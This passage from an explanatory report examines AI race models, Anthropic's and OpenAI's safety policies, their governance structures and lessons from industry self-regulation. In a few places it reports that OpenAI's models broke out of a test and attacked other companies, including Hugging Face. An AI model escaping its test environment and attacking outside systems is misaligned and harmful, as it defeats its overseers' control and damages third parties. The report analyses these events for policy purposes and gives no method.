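The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the winner takes the whole prize and that safety always slows development. Neither is quite true of the current market, where several developers have large businesses at once and customers pay for some kinds of safety. The model fits better if one developer could gain a permanent advantage, for instance by having its AI build better AI before anyone else could. The finding that more teams increase the danger also has an exception. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its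 own, extra teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which firms divide a budget between speed and safety. In this model too, more firms mean more spending on speed and a higher risk. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work.) Once the number of firms in the model passes a critical level, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A disaster would hit them whether or not they had taken part, so each may as well try to win.

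In the economists' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should cause its rivals to slow down as well, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. A promise achieves nothing in the two-firm game when L is below 2, because each firm has only two choices. In the economists' model, firms can adjust their pace by degrees, and they have less reason to hurry when a rival slows down. But the promise has to be credible, so a company that breaks one harms others as well as itself.

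### Whether a company with better motives can change the outcome

OpenAI began with the idea that an organization with a social mission should build AGI before companies that cared only about profit. After its board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, the economist Joshua Gans asked whether such a plan could have worked even under ideal conditions. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), he assumes that the dangers are real, that a safe version of AGI is possible, and that some funders will accept lower profits to get it, but concludes that the plan would still fail.

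His argument starts from prices. Suppose 80 of 100 customers would pay $10 for AGI, safe or unrestricted, and the other 20 would pay $10 for the safe version but $30 for the unrestricted one. A for-profit company with the market to itself sells both versions and collects $1,400. A socially minded company sells only the safe version, to everyone, and collects $1,000. Because it has to break even, it can spend at most $1,000 on developing AGI first, while its for-profit competitor can spend $1,400 and will usually win.

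A for-profit company might lose the race to AGI to a socially minded one by chance. Gans explains in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* that the outcome then depends on whether the for-profit company can still make money by arriving second. If it can't, the socially minded company keeps unrestricted AGI off the market. Gans thinks it more likely that the for-profit company enters anyway, leaving the socially minded one with no good response. Keeping its price high changes nothing, and if it cuts its price, the competitor does the same and more people end up using the unrestricted version. A socially minded company that expects this has little reason to try hard to win.

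Much of this argument depends on assuming that some buyers will pay extra for AI without restrictions, and that the socially minded company has influence only through what it sells, so it cannot invent a safety method that others copy or persuade a legislature. Gans's working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, held that such a company would have neither the incentive nor the ability to limit the use of unrestricted AGI once it faced competition. In the published version, Gans says that it could do so, but only at a prohibitive cost. Funders with enough money and patience might therefore make a difference, though Gans thinks that lasting safety requires a global project run by governments.

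### Anthropic's promise to pause

For more than two years, Anthropic seemed to have promised to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set thresholds of dangerous capability. If Anthropic couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model crossed a threshold, it would pause development and release.

The promise had an exception that most readers overlooked. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), traced it through the policy's footnotes. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, was much broader and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then press the US government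 to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pause commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could compress two years of AI progress into one. The policy recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep thorough records of its AI development, test its models' behavior and publish results. It says it cannot guarantee the safety of such advanced AI on its own.

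Anthropic kept its existing protections, including its bioweapons classifier, and added two forms of disclosure. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which the company grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead with them.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

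- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but even a long laboratory trial left it unclear how much real help they gave. Such uncertain results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.
- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the federal government was concentrating on competitiveness and growth.
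- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organization RAND had described a level of security meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and had said that nobody could yet achieve it.

Rivals are central to the policy itself, which describes a collective action problem, though they do not appear directly in any of the three. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation "has not yet arisen." It gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose, because it expected competition to make the promise too damaging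 to keep.

An appendix sets out how Anthropic would respond to competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This pledge ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that case, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

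These clauses do not cover delay in the case that worries critics most, a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. In the terms of the two-firm game, Anthropic has promised to hold back if it is alone at the front or if everyone else holds back. This is a sensible strategy when L is between 2 and 4, and it gives rivals some reason to behave well. But the evidence needed to trigger it is hard to get, and Anthropic itself judges that evidence. The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an excuse. If it goes ahead largely because others pose similar risks, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must both approve the Risk Report, which has to explain the comparison. Anthropic's record of versions shows that it has revised the policy several times since, most recently in July.

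Critics read the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that the policy always allowed for revision if other developers made no similar commitments. But he grants in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. One critic responding to that piece said Anthropic employees had told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. If so, Anthropic was partly responsible for the impression, and the footnote allowing revision is a poor defense.

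Williams and Freund, in an analysis published with the research group GovAI, were at first negative about Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but ended up mildly positive. They had never thought the company likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement to a promise it would not keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Even so, they thought that losing the promise made a dangerous release more likely. Anthropic would have damaged its reputation by breaking the promise, while an actual pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. A Risk Report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release will not get the same attention. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their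 own frameworks.

### Deadlines at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

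This is closer to Anthropic's old exit clause than to its new policy, under which Anthropic starts with lower requirements and may raise them. OpenAI starts with high requirements and may lower them only if it announces the change and remains more careful than the developer that prompted it. These conditions limit OpenAI but still allow a gradual decline. If the least careful company cuts its safeguards again, OpenAI can lower its own again and still be the more careful of the two. Armstrong and colleagues describe this pattern, in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

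Competition can also make a company less cautious without anyone invoking a clause. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported in September that two employees had e-mailed top executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked other companies.

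The warning and the reply are well documented because the reporters saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterward comes from the employees. According to Yang (2026), who summarized the story for the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety concern seriously, has channels for reporting concerns and has slowed some of its AI development. The reply to the employees mentions a release date but no rival, and even a company with no competitors can rush to meet a deadline it set itself. The link to competition comes from an outsider, Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security, who said OpenAI's security was what one would expect of a lab more interested in beating competitors than in protecting its own systems.

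Two people who left AI companies also link competition to weaker safety. David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's risk framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model releases, wrote that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the care he thought necessary. A researcher resigning from Anthropic said that the race for technical leadership was overriding safety there and at its rivals. Both accounts appear in a Xinhua report in The Beijing News (2026). The two came from rival companies and described the same pressure, though people who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees.

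OpenAI did eventually stop training its most advanced model and said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported. By then the attacks had become public, so continuing was probably much riskier than when the two employees wrote their e-mails.

### When rivalry makes companies safer

Competition can also reward caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an example from hiring. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press can have a similar effect.

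In the two-firm game, a race to the top would mean a bonus for holding back. When L = 1, both firms press on and finish with 5. If caution brought a firm an extra 2 through better staff and loyal customers, holding back would be more profitable as long as the rival did the same. If it brought in more than 3, holding back would always be more profitable. So a race to the top does not require any firm to sacrifice profit, but the reward for caution has to be large enough.

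Some evidence suggests that companies copy each other's safety measures. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted them. Some have also introduced classifiers against biological weapons. The classifiers are better evidence than the frameworks, because they add to the daily cost of running a model, while publishing a framework costs little. Amodei admits that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some because they believe it has pushed the industry closer to AI that builds its own successors.

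On November 30, 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and its shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company was also moving more than 100 people from its model-building teams to safety and security work. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Amodei may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory by January.

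Investors evidently did not treat the six-week delay as a disaster, which counts against the idea that markets punish any caution. But the delay was short, and rumors that weekend of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic may also have moved the shares. Another part of the same announcement is a better guide to how long Anthropic thinks it can hold back alone. Amodei wants all companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

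Rivals can also find faults that a company would prefer to ignore. They have the expertise to spot them and a commercial reason to talk about them, as Anthropic did when it explained why it would not put ads in its assistant. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. A monopolist would have no rival to test its models this way. This check works best on faults that outsiders can find by using the product, and it would not have revealed how OpenAI monitored its internal tests.

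The last argument for competition is that it keeps one company from holding too much power. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) points out that if developers learn to control very capable AI, whoever owns it can use it for their own ends, and nobody else may be strong enough to oversee them. It proposes publishing the models so that many people can adapt them to their own interests. In a market with several closed developers, no single company can dictate terms to everyone, which is a weaker form of the same protection.

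The argument for spreading power conflicts with the advice that follows most naturally from the race models, which is to have fewer teams. In the 2013 model, a lone team would take every precaution because it would have no competitors, but the model covers only accidents, not what the team might do with its success. The argument for spreading power leaves out accidents. It depends on people being able to control the systems, and if they can't, every additional developer adds another chance of an accident.

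## Company structures meant to restrain profit

Gans's model was built on the assumption that a socially minded company stays socially minded. Founders who want that have to arrange it, because directors can change their minds and investors can replace them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do so through their legal structures, which determine who appoints the directors, whose interests they must serve and who can sue them. A legal structure is harder to change than a safety policy, which a company can rewrite at will, so it should be the form of self-restraint most likely to hold under pressure.

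### Four legal forms

| | Who chooses the people in charge | Whom or what they must serve | Who can sue them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary corporation** | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
| **Public benefit corporation** | Shareholders | Shareholders, people the company affects and a stated public benefit | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| **Controlling non-profit** | Usually the existing directors | The non-profit's mission | The state attorney general |
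| **Purpose trust** | Whoever the trust document names, often the existing trustees | The trust's purpose | Whoever the trust document or a court names |

Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend money on safety because a disaster would hurt shareholders too. They have much less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter. Musk offered far more than the company's advisers thought it was worth, and in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum.

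As directors of a public benefit corporation, they could have taken that into account. But the law lets the directors decide how much weight to give each interest, and few people have the right to challenge their decision. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets shareholders sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, the $2 million threshold is about 24,000 shares. The other people whose interests the directors must weigh cannot sue over the balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that this corporate form lets directors consider the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

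Both companies also have a second body that can choose directors. At OpenAI it is the original non-profit, founded in 2015, which has no shareholders. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity." Anthropic added a purpose trust, in which trustees hold property to further an aim rather than to benefit particular people. The trust holds a single share in Anthropic, which carries the right to elect directors. A mission director is a director whom such a body appoints to protect the company's purpose.

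### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus says that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. Ortutay explains the qualification. The trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders have enough votes to decide those elections. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. The usual summary, that the trust appoints four directors and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, omits this consent requirement.

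The founders' 50.1% comes from one special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own together. The 50.1% applies to general shareholder votes but not to the election of the trust's directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders' percentage stays the same however many shares Anthropic sells to the public. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the special share's votes follow the public's. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Amazon and Google, both large investors, hold mostly non-voting shares.

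This protects Anthropic from a hedge fund that wants higher profits next quarter, but it also relies heavily on seven people. The special share pays them nothing, but each of them also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, or $4 billion after they give away the 80% they have pledged.

The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped choose the first trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also found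 in the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the trust can stop company decisions, but only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, so its directors had a chance to object.

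The trust has also had little experience holding a board majority. Its appointees first outnumbered the other directors on April 14, 2026, as the business ethicist Kingston noted. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned the next month. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found his seat still vacant in early October, so the trust's appointees were three of the six sitting directors and the chief executive could break ties. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

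### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about 26% of the business, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Its control depends on a special class of stock, not on that percentage, which neither attorney general's published terms mention. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the foundation alone appoints the directors of the business as long as it holds this stock. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not call that power exclusive.

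The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in exchange for two terms that go further than anything in public benefit law. On safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds. Anthropic's directors, by contrast, balance profit against the mission on every question, including safety.

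The weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. Until September 2026 the only exception was the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who attends meetings of the commercial board but has no vote there. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then joined on similar terms, which appears to satisfy the memorandum's requirement for a second such director within a year. The other directors have to protect the mission from the business while also running the business. The memorandum addresses this conflict with annual training in their duties, which the business's compliance chief helps to deliver. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

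### One dangerous model at three companies

Suppose a new model would bring in $10 billion in its first year, but five people on the safety team think it would let an amateur break into hospital networks. Structures meant to restrain profit matter if the chief executive has read the warning and still wants to release the model. If the chief executive agrees with the safety team, no special structure is needed, because the chief executive at any of the three companies can hold back a model.

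At OpenAI, an internal advisory group would assess the model and recommend safeguards, and then Sam Altman or someone he designates would decide. Kolter's committee could overrule him. Altman could not dismiss its members by himself. The foundation's board could presumably replace them, but Altman is on that board, and most of its other members also direct the business. If the board tried to reduce the committee's authority, it would have to warn the attorneys general. It would not have to announce that the committee had blocked a model or had looked at the staff's warning and done nothing.

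It is unclear whether a decision to release a model would reach Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on a release. If the board did consider it, a majority could stop the model. Suppose the three directors whom the founders elected want to release it and the three whom the trust elected do not, leaving the seventh director to decide. If she votes for release, the model goes out by four votes to three, because the trustees cannot replace her without the nominating committee's consent. The trustees could use their power over the three directors whom the trust elected, but those three already oppose the release.

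The public would learn something from Anthropic's Risk Reports, but the company need not disclose in them how the directors voted or whether the trustees objected. The trust makes no public filings of its own, and loops found in October that its governing agreement was not public.

Google DeepMind has no equivalent body. It belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation whose executives would decide on the release. Alphabet's directors could stop it and defend their decision in court by arguing that an attack on hospitals would badly harm the company, but no director is specifically responsible for protecting the hospitals. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of Alphabet's votes, so they could replace a board they considered too cautious or too reckless. Google included its motto, "Don't Be Evil," in its 2004 prospectus, but as Ortutay notes, the motto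 was not binding.

On paper, OpenAI's structure is the strictest of the three because a committee with one purpose can refuse a release. The five employees would still need someone on that committee to listen to them and be willing to act.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board has used its most drastic power once, on November 17, 2023, when it fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. Four days later OpenAI brought him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

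An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, led to the firing. The board that took over after the crisis oversaw the review, and Stokel-Walker writes that the precise dynamics remain contested. On the best evidence available, nobody had tried to stop a dangerous model. The crisis therefore does not show what happens when a board tries to stop one, though people often tell it as the story of a safety board that lost to financial interests.

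It does show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if the staff would leave with him, because a board can do little to make AI benefit humanity without employees. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*'s survey of legal developments, draws a broader lesson. OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist shareholders, who put pressure on boards through lawsuits and elections, but the greater threat to a private AI company's mission may come from the people and businesses around it. Employees can threaten to resign even if they have no vote. In the invented case, they might well be angry with a committee that had just blocked $10 billion of revenue and lowered the value of their shares.

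### The safety committee's record

Better evidence on safety came out by accident in May 2026, when Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said his committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, and its requests for more information had held up releases on many other occasions. Nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) calls the testimony encouraging, a judgment that carries some weight because the campaign considers the restructuring a major loss for the public. The lack of resistance could mean that OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter much to them. In the testimony the group quotes, Kolter did not say how long the delays lasted or which models they affected.

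In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. The committee's power to halt a release did not help, because the models did the damage before release. Its remit also covers the safety of model development, so it could have asked how the company was running its tests. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not have to be stopped. After the agents crashed a server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. Outsiders do not know whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time, though it oversaw the investigation afterward.

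Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had its own staff. A lawyer in the Musk case asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the non-profit employed safety researchers. Taylor replied that the commercial company "ensures safety" and that the non-profit was a "grantmaking organization." He was right that the foundation does not do research, but this is an odd description of a body that is supposed to have final authority on safety.

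The group also reviewed the 20 commitments in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general. It could confirm that OpenAI was keeping five, and it presumed the same of another eight because it saw no evidence to the contrary. It had doubts about, or could not yet judge, the remaining seven. The group is critical of OpenAI, and Christiano's appointment has since answered one of its complaints. Even so, the review suggests that the commitments are hard to check, because it was done by experienced lawyers who had followed the company closely for more than a year.

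### Two opposite complaints

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether their legal forms affect what they do. She concludes that the forms make little difference. All three companies say that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, yet they all "ultimately move to the beat of the market." She attributes this to the enormous amount of capital needed to train frontier models, because the companies have to satisfy the people who supply it.

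OpenAI's history supports her. It began as a non-profit, added a commercial arm with a cap on investors' profits and then removed the cap. Its original plan for the latest restructuring would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI dropped that part after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. So OpenAI did weaken its structure because it needed money, and it would have weakened it further if public officials had not had the power to object.

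Her conclusion is too strong if it means that companies always put profit first. Anthropic held out against the federal government over military use and surveillance, and it has delayed training its next model. But these examples are weak evidence that special structures work. Amodei announced the delay himself, and there is no public sign that the trust forced either decision. A company with the same founders and an ordinary board might have done the same.

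Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, have nearly the opposite worry, that mission directors have too much power. OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from people who want a profit, then let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of it to sacrifice. Investors cannot vote these guardians out, and a mission as broad as benefiting humanity provides no clear standard for judging them.

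Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard Law School, know of only one earlier company with guardians of this kind. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a board controlled by independent directors who would choose their own successors and protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever investments in protest, and Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territories. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted.

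The experience of one ice cream company is weak evidence for predictions about AI. The Ben & Jerry's directors were also trying to make a political gesture through a subsidiary that another company owned, whereas Kolter's committee has a narrower job and can do it by refusing permission. The point about accountability is stronger. If the committee blocked a harmless model that would have helped doctors diagnose cancer, patients would lose a great deal and could do nothing about it.

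These directors do have some accountability, though. The OpenAI Foundation answers to two attorneys general, who can take it to court. A large enough majority of Anthropic's investors used to be able to override its trust, a power Gioino (2026) calls a "kill switch" in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. Since the listing, the founders and employees can overrule the trust together. Fried and Reiter think few companies would accept guardians without some such power to override them. But giving that power to people with billions of dollars in company stock brings back Lévesque's problem, because they might be most tempted to use it when caution is expensive.

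Both complaints apply to the events of November 2023, when a small group of directors removed the head of one of the world's most important technology companies with little explanation. Commercial pressure reversed the decision within days.

### Lévesque's levers

Lévesque (2026), in *Coming Soon*, expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentive to put mission above profit, but also to make shareholder activism and legal claims under securities law possible. Lévesque counts both among the ways to hold companies to their missions.

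Shareholder activism has little chance of succeeding at Anthropic while the founders' special share exists. Even if every public shareholder supported a pension fund's proposal that the company publish its trust agreement, the founders could vote the proposal down. The campaign might embarrass the company into publishing the agreement, but the fund could not force it to.

Securities law gives outsiders more leverage over companies. Suppose a company tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If it skips the tests once and the share price falls by a fifth when the truth comes out, shareholders can sue for their losses. The company therefore has a financial reason to run the tests or stop claiming that it does. This makes honesty more likely but doesn't require caution, because a company that openly tells investors it will release dangerous models has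 not misled them. Gadinis expects disclosure to help in a milder way too, because shareholders ask questions and companies want to keep their trust.

Altman seems to share the concern about listing. In September 2026 he ruled out a listing that year, citing the work that safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Later that month he said OpenAI would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). This reasoning is awkward if taken at face value, because OpenAI's directors already have to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety, so a listing should make no difference to those decisions. The delay may also have less flattering explanations. The break-in at Hugging Face had become public only two months earlier, which made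 it a bad time to sell shares for any reason. OpenAI was also reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who want a return as well.

### Signs that a structure had worked

The best evidence that any of these structures works would be a costly decision that management opposed. It would be hard to argue that OpenAI's structure was only for show if Kolter's committee held back a model for six months against Altman's wishes, the delay cost the company billions of dollars, and the committee's members still had their seats a year later. No such decision has come to light at either company. The two formal delays in Kolter's testimony come closest, and they would be much stronger evidence if OpenAI published their dates, their length and the committee's reasons.

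A good structure might also prevent such confrontations. If Altman expects the committee to reject a model, he may add the safeguards before showing it to anyone, and to outsiders the committee will seem to do nothing. They could tell the difference if the company kept every draft of a release plan, noted what changed and why, and published the file a year or two later, once it no longer helped competitors. If managers repeatedly added protections because "the committee will ask," that would be good evidence that the committee mattered.

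The departure of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's stock market listing, planned for 2027, will test these structures whether or not the companies publish anything. When fewer than three of Anthropic's founders remain, their special share lapses, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that. The trustees, who have so far worked alongside founders with similar views, would then have to deal with public shareholders without them. At OpenAI, new investors may ask the foundation to give up some of its special rights. The foundation's board, most of whose members are also directors of the business, would have to decide whether to agree. The foundation would have to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before giving up its sole right to appoint directors.

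## Voluntary promises and industry self-policing

OpenAI's and Anthropic's legal structures bind only those two companies. Since 2023, developers have also made promises to governments, and sometimes to one another, about how they will test, protect and release their models. In September 2026 the White House made self-regulation its main response to a series of AI safety failures. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with or without government backing.

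### From a promise to a rule

Suppose a developer has a model that might help an amateur make a nerve agent. If the company has only promised to test its models responsibly, nobody can tell whether it has kept its promise, because almost any test could count as responsible. A published standard might instead name the test, the score above which the model counts as dangerous, and the safeguards the company will then add. An outsider who knew the score could tell whether the company had followed its standard, but the company runs the test and may keep the score private. With an audited standard, an outsider sees the score. Under a rule backed by penalties, the company also faces punishment if it releases a dangerous model without those safeguards.

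Most current arrangements are promises or published standards, such as safety frameworks. In the newest, developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia agreed to ten principles for "a human-centred approach" to AI (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise worded like that. Washington, however, has kept the rulebook for a voluntary federal framework from August 2026 private, to the annoyance of smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Without access to the rules, the public cannot hold companies to them.

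### Nuclear operators and chemical makers

Self-regulation has a long history outside AI, and two American industries that tried it after disasters got very different results.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect themselves. They feared that after another accident anywhere, the public might demand the closure of every plant, including the well-run ones. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

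The institute sends teams of experienced people, many of them borrowed from other utilities, to observe a plant's operations and grade them. Rees describes annual meetings at which the institute's head showed chief executives one another's grades. A poor grade could also raise a utility's insurance premiums. But the institute needed help from the government. It complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and achieved little. In 1987 the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then bluntly blamed the utility's senior management, and the utility's two top executives left.

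Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the following years. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the commission was tightening its own rules at the same time, and nobody can fully separate their effects.

In 1984, a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Later that decade, the American chemical industry's trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which required members to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. Members reported on their own progress. For years the association required no outside inspection and expelled nobody for falling short.

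Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the government's register of toxic emissions to follow more than 3,000 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. Companies that joined the program tended to be dirtier than similar companies that stayed out, and afterward they cleaned up more slowly. The study cannot show what members would have emitted without the program, since companies chose whether to join the association. But King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped. Their explanation is that a dirty company could improve its reputation by joining and then do little, because nobody would punish it.

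Both industries knew that one company's disaster would hurt the rest, so a shared fear is not enough. The nuclear institute also had four things that Responsible Care lacked in those years:

- standards specific enough for a visitor to say whether a plant met them
- inspectors whom the plant's owner did not choose
- a cost for failing, in money or in executives' careers
- a regulator that could close a plant if the industry did not deal with it

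Two cases give only weak support for general rules. The utilities also had another advantage that AI developers cannot copy. In 1979 each sold electricity in its own territory at prices the state approved, so a careful utility did not lose customers to a careless one. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, urges AI companies to learn from the nuclear industry, but they could copy its inspections more easily than its lack of competition.

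### Whether companies did what they promised in 2023

In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight promises, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks and protect their model weights. (Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who steals them has the model.) The White House created no way to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

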